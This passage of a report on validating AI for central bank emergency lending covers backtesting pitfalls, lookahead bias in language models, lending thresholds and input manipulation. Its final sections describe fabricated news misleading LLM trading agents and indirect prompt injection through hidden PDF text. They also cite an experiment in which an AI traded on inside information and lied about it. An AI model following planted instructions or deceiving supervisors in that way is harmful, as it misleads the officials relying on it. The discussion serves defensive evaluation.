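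The way analysts divide the data can also make a model look better than it is. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) compared cross-validation with recursive real-time estimation. Cross-validation sets aside randomly chosen observations and trains the model on the rest, so a model might train on Spain in 2009 and then "predict" Spain in 2008. Recursive real-time estimation moves forward through the years, training the model at each date only on earlier data. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, warns that a model that looks strong on random splits can do much worse when the data are split chronologically.

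### A model that held up in 2020

Some of the best evidence that a model can work in a crisis comes from *Financial Regulation and AI* (2025), by Christopher Clayton of Yale and Antonio Coppola of Stanford. They used quarterly records from the data company FactSet, beginning in 2005, that show which institutional investors held which securities.

Their model is a graph transformer, which learns from a network. Each investor and each asset is a point in the network, and each holding is a line linking an investor to an asset. The model first describes every point with a list of numbers, based on features such as the type of fund or the interest that a bond pays. It then updates an investor's numbers using those of the assets it holds, and an asset's numbers using those of its holders. It learns how much weight to give each connection. After three rounds of updates, a fund's numbers reflect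 its bonds, the other holders of those bonds and what else those holders own. The price data in the fire-sale example lacked this kind of information.

The model applies the same rules to every investor and asset, so it can assess a new fund or security without retraining. Clayton and Coppola trained it to fill in holdings they had hidden and to forecast the next quarter's trades. They chose not to train it directly on fire sales because it might have fitted the few past examples too closely.

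On quarters left out of training, the correlation between reconstructed and actual holdings was above 0.90. For trades it was just under 0.30, which means the forecasts explained about 9 percent of the variation. That share is modest, but trades are hard to predict. The result was similar when Clayton and Coppola looked only at active fund managers, so the model was not just predicting the mechanical trades of index funds.

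Accuracy also held up in periods of market stress, but for most of these periods the evidence is weaker than it looks. Clayton and Coppola assigned whole quarters to training or testing, so the model could learn from quarters after the one it was predicting. Their chart of results over time also combines training and test quarters. The Covid crash of 2020 was a stricter test because they used no training data from after the third quarter of 2019, and the model still forecast the pattern of trades well.

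The forecasts in the 2025 paper left out the average change in holdings of each asset, which matters in a fire sale. Clayton and Coppola subtracted this average, so the model predicted which investors would sell more of a bond than its other holders did. If ten identical funds all sold a tenth of their bonds, there would be no difference between them to predict.

The later version of their work, Clayton and Coppola (2026), comes closer to measuring the damage. *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* covered non-bank financial firms with nearly $40 trillion of wealth and tested how well the model explained differences in returns between assets during stress events. The model had more than ten times the explanatory power of traditional approaches. If a traditional approach explained 2 percent of the differences, however, a tenfold gain would still leave 80 percent unexplained. The model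 also forecast trading much better than existing approaches, including in crises, and beat existing measures of systemic risk for individual institutions.

Clayton and Coppola also withheld entire asset classes and groups of investors from training, and the model's estimates for them were still informative. This is a good test for distribution shift, because a crisis may begin in a kind of security that hardly existed when the model was trained.

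An emergency lender could use such a model to judge which assets investors are likely to dump, and so which collateral may lose value. It would have helped less with SVB, because the model covers funds and other non-banks, and because the holdings data in the 2025 paper were quarterly, whereas SVB's depositors left within two days.

### Why a forecast can help even when markets adapt

Clayton and Coppola also built a theoretical model of what a regulator should do with such forecasts. Financial firms first choose their assets. Later some of them have to sell early, to buyers who can make less use of the assets, and the price falls as more is sold. The regulator can tax these sales, or subsidise firms for keeping their assets. Clayton and Coppola give lending of last resort as an example of the subsidy. With only one asset, their rule for the best intervention comes down to:

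*size of intervention = (effect on the price × expected forced sales) ÷ cost of intervening*

A predictive model improves only the estimate of forced sales. Suppose forced sales are equally likely to be $10 billion or $50 billion. Without a forecast, the regulator prepares for the average of $30 billion, which is too much if sales are $10 billion and too little if they are $50 billion. A perfect forecast would let the regulator match the intervention to the sales.

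In the theory, the expected gain from intervening is proportional to the variance of the intervention plus the square of its average. With sales measured in billions of dollars, this sum is 30², or 900, without a forecast and 30² + 20², or 1,300, with one, an improvement of 44 percent. If the intervention had no effect on the price, the regulator would gain nothing with or without a forecast. A forecast is therefore most useful where the regulator already has good reason to think that its intervention works.

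The theory allows for the Lucas critique, because firms choose their assets knowing that the regulator may step in. They may buy more of the assets that are likely to need support, and with a subsidy this moral hazard grows with the average size of the rescue. But a purely predictive model changes where and when the help goes, not its average size, which stays at $30 billion in the example. Under the theory's assumptions, better forecasts therefore do not worsen the extra moral hazard from the subsidy.

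Keeping the average unchanged may be harder in practice than in theory. In *AI could spot the next financial crisis*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Coppola warns that investors may move their risks to places regulators cannot see, and thinks the approach needs much more research before central banks adopt it.

AFTLab's *Financial Regulation and AI* (2026), the summary of a seminar Coppola gave at Stanford, says that the best policy depends on how much forced selling there would be without intervention. Data from past crises rarely show this. In March 2020 the Fed cut interest rates, bought bonds and opened emergency lending facilities, so some investors who would have sold did not need to. A model trained on that quarter may underestimate the selling in a crisis where help comes later.

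### Where Danielsson and Uthemann disagree

Danielsson and Uthemann are much more pessimistic about learning from past crises. They trace every crisis to the same three weaknesses: too much borrowing, a rush to safety under stress, and a system so opaque that firms stop trusting one another. But they argue that the details of each crisis are unique and that authorities usually learn only afterwards which data they should have watched. In 2008 the crucial details were how banks had packaged subprime mortgages and which parts of the packages they had kept.

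They also point out that authorities would have prevented a crisis they had seen coming. This creates a problem for any warning system that works. Suppose 20 crises are developing and a model flags 18. The authorities act on the warnings and prevent 15. Five still happen, including the two the model missed. Its miss rate is 10 percent for all the developing crises but 40 percent for those that happen.

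Both sides take the Lucas critique seriously, and Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI might react better than people during a crisis once people have set the objectives. They disagree about whether the next crisis will resemble the past in the ways that matter. In Clayton and Coppola's theory, everyone starts with the same beliefs about which conditions are possible and how likely each is. Danielsson and Uthemann think the worst crises are ones that nobody had considered.

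The 2020 result counts against the strongest version of that view. The training data contained nothing like a pandemic, but the model could still forecast who would trade what. Perhaps the causes of crises vary more than the pressures that make investors sell. An official deciding on a loan during a panic needs to know who will sell next more than what started the panic, so Clayton and Coppola's evidence is more relevant to that decision. But it covers only one crisis that the model had no chance to learn from, and even a clear success in one crisis is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95 percent.

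### Why past crises flatter language models

A language model's training text includes descriptions of how famous crises ended. An official might test a model by asking whether the Fed should lend to the investment bank Lehman Brothers on Friday 12 September 2008. Lehman filed for bankruptcy the following Monday, and thousands of articles and books describe what happened next. The official cannot tell whether a good answer came from reasoning about Lehman's finances or from recalling those articles and books.

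Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) found a way to measure this effect in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model put the probability of a rise at about 99.99 percent. The prompt contained no news, so the answer had to come from the model's training data.

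The model predicted share prices from news headlines more accurately for the companies and dates it recalled best. A one-standard-deviation rise in recall strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about a third. For forecasts of company investment, the increase was about 12 percent. Both patterns disappeared for events after December 2023, when the training data ended.

Remembered outcomes can greatly distort a model's results on past data. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) tested five fairly small language models on the shares of five very large companies, using a method that weakens the influence of remembered outcomes without retraining the model. For the most affected model, the average correction to its returns on past data was −67.1 percent. The correction also raised the correlation between 11 models' rankings on past data and their rankings on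 later data from 0.779 to 0.846. Hindsight can therefore lead a central bank to choose the wrong model, or to trust a model too much.

Events after the training cutoff give the cleanest test, provided that staff also switch off web search. But those events may include only one bank failure or none, and a newer version of the model will have a later cutoff. A central bank could instead use a model trained only on older text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a set of models trained from scratch, each on text up to a particular year. These models can be tested on later crises that they have not read about, but they are far smaller than the leading models, so their results are weak evidence about the system that officials would consult.

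Staff can test that system on older crises by disguising the cases with different names, dates, currencies and amounts. However, Gao and colleagues warn that removing names and dates leaves subtler traces. A bank that has 94 percent of its deposits uninsured and loses a quarter of its deposits in one day is recognisable as SVB under any name. Staff should therefore ask the model which real case the disguised one is based on. They can also change a fact that decided the outcome, such as by removing most of the bank's losses on bonds. If the model still gives the historical answer, it is probably recalling it.

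A model can't remember how an invented crisis ended, because nobody has written about it. But the staff who write the case also decide which answers are correct, and their assumptions may be wrong. If they assume that depositors calm down after a loan, a model that shares the assumption will score well even if real depositors would keep withdrawing their money. Invented cases are therefore better at exposing bad mistakes than at showing that a model is accurate.

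### What forecasting contests add

Forecasting contests offer strong evidence on the other side. Their questions concern events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between AI systems, which it calls bots, and professional human forecasters. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 of the same questions.

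Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the team of professionals led the team of bots by only 0.26 points per question that summer, a gap that could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

Other contests have produced similar results. In 2026, ForecastBench's organisers concluded that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further, saying that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Memorisation cannot explain these results, which make it hard to argue that AI fails whenever events are new.

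They do not show how AI would perform during a bank run. Typical questions in the spring contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Nobody's forecast was likely to change the answer. In a run, officials act on the forecast within hours, often using confidential data, and depositors respond to what they do. A contest average can also hide poor performance on the few questions where conditions change suddenly. The standard instructions that Metaculus gives its own bots tell them to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions and dangerous during a run. (None of those bots reached the top ten in spring 2026, and other entrants could write their own instructions.)

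Officials also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance that withdrawals stop if the central bank lends $6 billion tonight. Alexander lists these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting. Such forecasts are hard to test because a central bank that lends never learns what would have happened without the loan. Comparing banks that received loans with banks that did not is misleading, since central banks try to lend to sound banks, which were more likely to survive anyway.

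### A testing procedure

A central bank could test a model for emergency lending in this order:

1. **Set the pass mark.** Write down the question the model will answer, the simple method it has to beat and the results that would rule it out. Do this before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to find excuses for a model that has already taken a year's work.
2. **Fix the version.** Record the model, its training cutoff and its instructions. If the supplier updates the model, repeat the test.
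3. **Group crises by cause.** Treat the countries or banks caught in one wave as one group, and keep the whole group out of training when testing on it.
4. **Follow the calendar.** For each date, give the model only the figures that officials had at the time. Later revisions can reveal losses that nobody knew about.
5. **Score crises separately.** Compare the model with the simple method and with staff estimates on crisis cases alone, and count false alarms on calm days.
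6. **Check language models for memory.** Ask what the model recalls without giving it the facts of the case. Then compare its answers on the original, disguised and altered versions, and add events after its cutoff and invented crises.
7. **Change the conditions.** Withhold a whole type of bank or asset from training. Test the model across a past policy change, and in a simulated fire sale where the usual buyers are selling. (Banks that deliberately feed it misleading data need separate tests.)
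8. **Check the stated uncertainty.** If the model gives 90 percent ranges, count how often the outcome falls inside them during stress.
9. **Run it silently.** For several months, record the model's forecasts each day without showing them to the officials who decide, and score them once the outcomes are known.

A model should not advise on emergency loans if it fails to beat the simple method on crises it has not seen, however well it does on ordinary days. Neither should a language model whose advantage disappears when staff disguise the cases, or any model whose ranges are much too narrow. If outcomes fell outside a model's 90 percent ranges in four out of ten independent stress episodes, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because correct ranges would have only about a 1 percent chance of missing four or more.

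A central bank cannot reasonably require proof that a model misses fewer than 10 percent of crises, because that would take 29 independent crises without a miss, and most central banks will have only a handful to test on. Even if a model passes every step, officials should use its warnings mainly as a reason to look more closely at a bank, and should treat the absence of a warning as only weak evidence that the bank is sound.

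## Turning an AI estimate of solvency into a decision to lend

An AI system that has passed its tests can give officials an estimate of how likely a bank is to be insolvent. Officials still have to decide how high that probability must be before they refuse to lend, which depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

In a hypothetical case, a regional bank asks its central bank at 2 p.m. for $20 billion by 6 p.m. The regional bank has $10 billion in cash, plus loans and bonds that it records at $50 billion. It owes its depositors $50 billion, so it is insolvent if the loans and bonds are really worth less than $40 billion.

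### The lending threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the bank is insolvent. Lending to an insolvent bank costs *A* more than refusing it, and refusing a solvent bank costs *B* more than lending to it.

If the central bank lends, its expected cost is *p* × *A*. If it refuses, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Lending is cheaper when

*pA* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*A* + *B*).

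With *A* and *B* both at $10 billion, the threshold is 0.5, and the central bank should lend if the bank is more likely to be solvent than not. If refusing a solvent bank were four times as costly as lending to an insolvent one, the threshold would be 0.8. *Two Stochastic Control Problems In Capital Structure and Portfolio Choice* (2021), a mathematical study, uses the same form of threshold for closing banks and sets it at 80 percent. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so officials who cannot agree on dollar amounts may still agree that one mistake is twice as bad as the other.

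*A* could reach $10 billion like this:

- **Loss on the loan: $6 billion.** The bank pledges business loans as collateral. If it fails, the central bank sells them for $14 billion.
- **Further losses at the bank: $3 billion.** Freixas and Parigi (2019), in a handbook chapter on the lender of last resort, describe how an insolvent bank may "gamble for resurrection". It puts borrowed money into projects that lose money on average, because its owners gain if the gamble succeeds and have little left to lose if it fails.
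- **Moral hazard at other banks: $3 billion.**
- **Disruption avoided: minus $2 billion.** Even an insolvent bank's sudden closure harms its customers and other banks, and the loan prevents or softens that.

The last item could be far larger for a bank whose failure would start runs elsewhere. If it outweighed the other three, *A* would be negative, and the central bank should lend even to a bank it knew to be insolvent.

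*B* is mainly the value lost by closing a sound bank, since a receiver (the official who winds up a failed bank) may collect less on its loans than the bank would have. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of the US evidence, treats a loss of 20 percent of a bank's value as an extreme assumption. Half that rate on $60 billion of assets gives a loss of $6 billion. Runs on other banks and the harm to borrowers who lose their lender might add $4 billion.

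There is historical evidence that refusing to lend does harm. In the Great Depression, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta lent generously to banks under pressure, while the St. Louis Fed followed a different policy. Correia and colleagues cite a comparison in which significantly fewer banks suspended business under the Atlanta Fed and the local economy recovered faster.

Who should set *A* and *B* depends on who would pay for a loss. Goodhart (1999), in *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort*, argues that a central bank can manage a rescue alone only while its own capital can absorb the possible loss. Beyond that point the government pays, so it also decides. A governor might therefore set the costs for small loans, but a finance minister should agree to them when $10 billion is at stake. They could set figures for a few sizes of bank before a crisis and adjust them on the day. Officials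 should ask the AI system for *p* rather than a recommendation, because a recommendation would have some ratio of *A* to *B* built into it, and the system's developers should not set those costs.

### How one flag can support opposite decisions

Before consulting the AI system, officials put *p* at 0.2, based on the bank's last examination and its reason for requesting a loan. That reason can greatly affect *p*. In November 1985, the Bank of New York needed an enormous overnight loan because a computer fault had stopped it from collecting payments for the bonds it sold. Goodhart calls it patently solvent, so *p* was close to zero. But he considers such cases exceptions, because a bank usually turns to the central bank after other lenders have begun to doubt it.

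The AI system then flags the regional bank as insolvent. In calm periods it catches 90 percent of insolvent banks and wrongly flags 10 percent of solvent ones. In a crisis its false alarms might rise to 40 percent, because sound banks that are losing deposits start to look like failing ones. Of 100 banks like this one, 20 are insolvent and 80 are solvent:

| | Calm-period error rates | Crisis error rates |
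|---|---|---|
| Insolvent banks flagged | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Solvent banks flagged | 8 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Probability that a flagged bank is insolvent | 18/26 = 0.69 | 18/50 = 0.36 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.5 | Refuse | Lend |

The system's output is the same in both columns. An official who knows only that it is "90 percent accurate" cannot tell which column applies.

The decision changes when the false alarm rate passes 22.5 percent, because at that rate the system flags 18 of the 80 solvent banks, as many as the insolvent banks it flags. Officials therefore only need to know whether the rate is above or below 22.5 percent. If staff test the system on 20 banks that came through past crises and proved sound, they should expect about two false alarms at the calm rate and eight at the crisis rate, so even a small test can help tell the two rates apart.

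With crisis error rates, the central bank lends whether or not the system flags the bank, because *p* falls to 0.04 without a flag and rises only to 0.36 with one. Officials would therefore have no reason to wait for the result. With calm-period error rates, consulting the system halves the expected cost of the decision, from $2 billion to $1 billion.

The starting estimate matters as much as the error rates. If officials had begun at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the flag would have raised *p* to 0.69 even with a false alarm rate of 40 percent, and they should have refused to lend.

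### The price of delay

Officials who are unsure will want more information. At *p* = 0.36, the expected cost of lending is 0.36 × $10 billion, or $3.6 billion. Even perfect information would save only that amount, by letting the central bank lend only if the bank was solvent. If each hour of delay costs $1 billion, as depositors leave and the bank sells assets cheaply, waiting more than 3.6 hours (past 5:36 p.m. for a bank that called at 2 p.m.) would cost more than any information could save.

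Real information is worth less because it can be wrong. Suppose examiners could check the bank's largest loans in two hours and would judge its solvency correctly 80 percent of the time. Acting on their answer would lower the expected cost by $1.6 billion, from $3.6 billion to $2 billion. But waiting two hours would cost $2 billion, so the central bank should lend without the check. If an AI system that reads loan files cut the work to one hour with no loss of accuracy, the check would be worth making. AI could therefore help more by speeding up the examiners than by giving a second opinion on solvency.

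The hour of delay in which a payment system closes may do more harm than all the other hours together, as Silicon Valley Bank's failed transfers suggest. Delay can also make the run worse. *Pitfalls and Optimal Design of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Schilling, 2026) models a central bank with unlimited money that lends late. In the model, late support protects depositors who withdraw early and shifts losses, through inflation, onto those who stay. Patient depositors then have a reason to leave even a bank with sound assets.

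Much of the delay in emergency lending happens before the bank asks the central bank for a loan. In *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, Goodhart and Lastra (2023) attribute this to the stigma of borrowing. They propose keeping the loan secret and charging only slightly more than the market rate for about the first month, then raising the rate and later disclosing the loan. Other economists think the stigma is a minor problem that does not justify secrecy. If Goodhart and Lastra are right, their proposal could lead banks to ask earlier, giving officials days instead of hours to examine them.

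### When good collateral makes the estimate matter less

The largest item in *A* is the $6 billion loss on the loan, which a central bank can reduce by taking better collateral or a larger haircut. In the example, the bank pledges business loans with a stated value of $25 billion and can borrow $20 billion after a 20 percent haircut. If the bank is insolvent, the pledged loans turn out to be worth 56 cents on the dollar, which is realistic for weak loans. According to Correia and colleagues, receivers of failed US national banks between 1865 and 1941 collected 89 cents on each dollar of assets that examiners had rated good and 54 cents on those rated doubtful.

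With a 44 percent haircut, the central bank would get its money back even if the collateral were worth only 56 cents on the dollar, but the bank would have to pledge about $36 billion of loans. *A* would then fall from $10 billion to $4 billion, and the threshold would rise to 10/14, or 0.71. That is above 0.69, so the central bank should lend whichever error rates apply. Pledging government bonds would have the same effect with a much smaller haircut.

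Goodhart points out that Bagehot's own test applied to the collateral. The Bank of England had no quick way to find out whether a borrower was solvent, but it could judge whether the bills it was offered would be paid. A central bank that is offered enough good collateral can do the same and use AI mainly to value that collateral.

This approach has three limits. First, collateral may only move a loss to someone else. If the central bank takes the best assets, less remains for depositors and the deposit insurer. Suppose the insurer, which is also a public body, bears $3 billion of the $6 billion loss. For the public sector as a whole, *A* then falls only to $7 billion and the threshold rises only to 0.59. With calm-period error rates, the central bank should again refuse to lend.

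Second, a bank that asks for emergency lending may have little good collateral left. Goodhart notes that banks first use their good collateral to borrow in the market, especially if the central bank charges a high rate.

The third limit is that a recommendation to minimise the loss on one loan would miss how the central bank's choice of collateral affects other banks. Choi, Santos and Yorulmazer (2017), in *A Theory of Collateral for the Lender of Last Resort*, model a market in which lenders cannot tell good collateral from bad. If the central bank accepts only good collateral, the collateral left in the market is worse on average, and lenders may stop lending even to banks that could have borrowed before. Accepting weaker collateral exposes the central bank to losses but can revive the market, and in some conditions it is the better policy.

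### How the decision changes the bank's chances

The central bank's decision can change whether a bank is solvent, which the calculation so far has not taken into account. Rochet and Vives (2004) show how in *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort*. In their model, professional investors have lent to a bank and can demand their money back early. Each has a slightly different private estimate of what the bank's assets are worth, and withdraws if failure seems likely enough. If withdrawals exceed the bank's cash, the bank has to sell assets at a discount.

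The regional bank can illustrate the model. Suppose its depositors are all investors of this kind, who withdraw if they think the chance of failure is above 40 percent. Assets sold in a hurry fetch 80 percent of their value, so each dollar raised costs the bank an extra 25 cents. If the investors' estimates are very precise, those on the borderline of withdrawing consider every level of withdrawals by the others equally likely. They see a 40 percent chance of failure if the bank can survive withdrawals of up to 60 percent, which is $30 billion. The bank would cover $10 billion of that from cash and raise $20 billion by selling assets. The value of loans and bonds below which it fails is therefore

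$40 billion + 0.25 × $20 billion = $45 billion.

If the bank's loans and bonds are worth less than $40 billion, it is insolvent. Between $40 billion and $45 billion, it could repay everyone if they waited, but it fails because they don't. The central bank can narrow this range by promising in advance to lend to any solvent bank. If the central bank charges 2 percent, the extra cost is 2 cents per dollar instead of 25, and the bank fails only below $40.4 billion. The promise would therefore save a bank whose loans and bonds are worth $42 billion.

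The timing of central bank lending also matters. Rochet and Vives consider a central bank that steps in only during the crisis and lends what a bank cannot raise in the market. This prevents some early closures, but the same banks eventually fail.

A recommendation that treats *p* as a fixed fact can therefore be wrong. A model trained on past failures learns to recognise banks below $45 billion, including some that were solvent. If officials read its output as the probability of insolvency, they will refuse banks that a loan would have saved. Each refused bank that then fails will look like a correct prediction. Goodhart and Lastra say that nobody will ever know whether a Fed loan could have kept Lehman Brothers solvent, so staff cannot score a model on that case.

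The estimate can also affect the bank if it becomes public. In the model, investors' differing private information keeps the outcome tied to the bank's real condition. A precise public signal can let them coordinate on a run that would not otherwise happen. An accurate AI solvency score could do this if it leaked, and so could a public refusal to lend.

Knowing for certain whether a bank is solvent would not settle whether to lend to it. When Rochet and Vives extend their model to include managers who work harder if they fear closure, the best point at which to close a bank generally differs from the point of insolvency. In that model, the authorities should close some solvent banks if the incentive problem is severe and help some insolvent ones if it is moderate, though the money for that help may have to come from the government or the deposit insurer.

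### Asking for two forecasts

As with withdrawals, officials should ask the AI system for two forecasts: how likely the bank is to fail with the loan, and how likely it is to fail without it. *A* now applies to banks that fail even with the loan, and *B* to banks that only the loan would save. Here are two banks for which the system gives the same 69 percent chance of failure without help:

| | First bank | Second bank |
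|---|---|---|
| Fails without the loan | 69% | 69% |
| Fails even with the loan | 20% | 60% |
| Saved by the loan | 49% | 9% |
| Expected cost of lending | $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Expected cost of refusing | $4.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Cheaper decision | Lend | Refuse |

The general rule is to lend if the probability of failure with the loan is below *B*/(*A* + *B*) times the probability of failure without it. The original rule is the special case in which a refused bank is certain to fail. Both probabilities are conditional forecasts, which are hard to test, so officials should expect wide ranges. The forecast with the loan should also allow for the chance that news of the loan frightens depositors.

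Correia and colleagues estimate that 8 percent of national bank failures before federal deposit insurance resulted from runs on solvent banks, assuming failure itself destroyed no value. The share rises to 22 percent if failure destroyed 20 percent of a bank's value. About 58 percent of the failures with deposit records involved runs, so runs on solvent banks made up very roughly 14 to 38 percent of the failures involving runs. If a loan could save only that share of the banks that would otherwise fail, lending to all of them would be worthwhile only if *B* were at least 6 times *A* at the low end of that range, or 1.6 times *A* at the high end.

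This makes the starting estimate of 0.2 look optimistic, but the historical figures may be too pessimistic for a central bank to use because they cover only banks that failed. Sound banks also suffer runs and may ask for help. In the past, such banks usually survived by borrowing from other banks, raising new capital or temporarily suspending withdrawals. A bank with four hours left may have none of these options. Given these figures, officials still need specific evidence about the bank before assuming it is merely short of cash.

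### How one rescue affects the next crisis

Banks also react to the central bank's policy over time. In the single-period version of Goodhart and Huang's (1999) *A Model of the Lender of Last Resort*, the central bank should rescue only banks above a certain size. Over many periods, the best policy depends on the probability and effects of failure, and on the likelihood that a bank asking for help is insolvent. Banks take more risk when the central bank is concerned mainly with contagion (failure spreading from bank to bank) and rescues too readily, and less when it is concerned mainly with moral hazard and rarely rescues any bank. In a version of the paper for the International Monetary Fund, Huang and Goodhart find that when the central bank has both concerns, its incentive to rescue is only slightly weaker than with contagion alone.

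Today's lending policy thus helps determine *p* for the banks that ask for loans in the next crisis. An AI system trained during years of strict policy may underestimate *p* after a series of generous rescues. A system that assesses each loan separately may also recommend too many loans, because each additional rescue seems to have little effect on how other banks behave.

The two models have different implications for how much a central bank should reveal. Rochet and Vives's promise works because investors know about it in advance, while Goodhart and Huang provide a rationale for "constructive ambiguity", which leaves banks unsure whether the central bank will rescue them. A central bank could publicly promise to lend to solvent banks while keeping its cost estimates and its threshold confidential. Confidentiality would also make it harder for a bank to adjust its figures to just meet the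 threshold. Banks would have a motive to do so. In *Two Stochastic Control Problems In Capital Structure and Portfolio Choice*, a bank gains by making its accounts more uncertain, which hides its risk of insolvency and delays its closure.

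## Checking the inputs for manipulation

The regional bank that asked for $20 billion at 2 p.m. also supplied many of the figures behind the AI's estimate of its solvency. Its managers want the loan, and others may profit if the central bank grants or refuses it. Officials therefore need to know who could have influenced each input.

| Input | Who could bend it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, deposit figures and collateral valuations | The borrower | To get a loan, a larger loan or a smaller haircut |
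| Market prices | Funds that own the bank's securities or have bet against them | To profit from a fall, or from the rescue that follows |
| News and social media | Speculators, fraudsters, hostile states | To start a run or make a sound bank look insolvent |
| Documents that a language model reads | The borrower, its customers, anyone else who wrote part of the file | To get a favourable summary |
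| Data and models from vendors | Hackers, dishonest employees, hostile states | To mislead many institutions at once |

### Window-dressing and Goodhart's law

Much of this influence is likely to be legal. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the most common malicious use of AI in finance to come from employees who are careful to stay within the law. They connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the 1974 observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it to control people's behaviour.

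Suppose a model has learned from past failures that weak banks hold little cash at the end of the month. The regional bank has $10 billion of cash and $60 billion of assets, a ratio of 17 percent. If it borrows another $10 billion for the last night of the month, it can report 29 percent. Its average for the month is still about 17 percent, and it is no safer than before. Once many banks do this, the month-end figure no longer separates weak banks from strong ones.

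A bank can also choose collateral that exploits the model's errors. Suppose a model values each loan in a group of business loans at 90 cents on the dollar. This is right on average, but half the loans are worth 100 cents and half only 80. The bank knows its customers well enough to tell which loans are worse, and it pledges those. With a 10 percent haircut, the central bank lends 81 cents against loans worth 80. A test on randomly chosen loans would have missed this problem, because the model is right on average when the bank doesn't select the loans.

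AI could make such gaming easier. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that a bank can use AI to look for forms of borrowing, perhaps through derivatives, that carry the same risk as ordinary debt but count differently under the rules. Danielsson calls such legal gaming "adversarial compliance" and adds that AI could help a portfolio pass a stress test without reducing its risk. If banks use similar AI, they may hide similar risks, which then come to light at the same time.

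These are arguments about incentives, and neither source measures how often banks do this. However, SVB's managers lowered their measured cash needs by changing assumptions, without using AI. Danielsson also cites a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI system, told to obey securities law and maximise profits, traded on inside information and then lied about it. A bank's AI might therefore mislead a supervisor without any manager asking it to.

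### False reports that move depositors and the model

In 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead, and the London market rallied before the hoax was discovered. Danielsson uses the case to show that an attack on the financial system does not have to involve a real event. A convincing fake video about a failing bank could now reach depositors everywhere within seconds, and they might start withdrawing their money before anyone could check it.

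According to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025), two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, used AI to make headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe, to test how people might react. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6 percent of the 500 UK residents polled said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing such content, and another 27.2 percent somewhat likely. The firms estimated that £10 of targeted advertising could shift up to £1 million of deposits. The estimate is based on what people said they would do, and many of them might do nothing, so it is weak evidence about the size of a real run.

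There is better evidence that false reports can sway AI systems. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave fabricated information to an AI trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Over thousands of trials on 15 US stocks, fabricated information changed the agent's decision 62 percent of the time, while planted instructions to abandon its rules did so only 14 percent of the time. The agent's job was to act on news, so a false story could mislead it without making it break any of its rules.

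More capable models were only somewhat harder to manipulate. In a smaller test with five of the strongest attacks, the decision changed in 65 percent of cases with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 44 percent with GPT-4o and 45 percent with GPT-5, a reasoning model. In another test, on three stocks, a single fabricated claim changed every decision even when the researchers added up to 240 ordinary headlines to the news feed.

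*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested three newer low-cost models with an invented report that a company was under investigation. Two sold in every case, and the third, GPT-5.6 Luna, sold in 77 percent of cases. Luna was more careful with two real hoaxes, a 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the news needed confirmation.

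Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28 percent of cases when given the original 2013 tweet, and it often named the hoax. It sold in 96 percent when "the President" replaced "Barack Obama" in the tweet. It apparently recognized the old hoax from its training data, which would not help it with a new one.

These results do not give an error rate for emergency lending. A trading agent has to buy, sell or hold from a short summary, while a central bank's system would also have payment records and examination reports. But a false report can contaminate those data too.

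Suppose someone posts a forged letter in which a larger bank cancels a regional bank's credit line. Depositors start to withdraw, and the regional bank calls the central bank an hour later. Officials had put the chance of insolvency at 0.2. The AI system treats such a letter as three times as likely to appear when a bank is insolvent as when it is solvent, which raises the estimate to 0.43. It treats heavy withdrawals the same way, which raises the estimate to 0.69. But the letter is fake and caused the withdrawals, so neither is evidence about solvency, and the estimate should still be 0.2.

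With a threshold of 0.5, the fake has turned a decision to lend into a refusal. It should have strengthened the case for lending, because the run makes the bank more likely to fail without a loan, and a prompt loan could stop most of that damage. If the chance of failure is 20 percent with the loan and 60 percent without it, the central bank should lend.

A falling share price may also seem to confirm the rumour. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which AI agents followed the decisions they had measured. A fake headline lowered the price by 0.1 percent without any agents and by almost 10 percent with 400. The simulated market was thin, and deeper markets needed more agents to crash. Still, when a central bank sees a damaging report and a falling share price, the same false information may be behind both.

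### Instructions planted in documents

A borrower's file may contain instructions meant for the language model that reads it, not for the official. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone places such an instruction in a document and the model follows it instead of treating it as part of the material. The official may not see the instruction, because a PDF can contain text that the model receives but that doesn't appear on the page.

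People in other fields already hide instructions to language models in documents. *PhantomLint* (2025), a study of hidden text, found such instructions in academic papers, theses, web pages and many CVs. Almost all the instructions in the CVs were to recommend hiring the candidate, or something similar. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites studies in which hidden text changed the scores that language models gave to academic papers.

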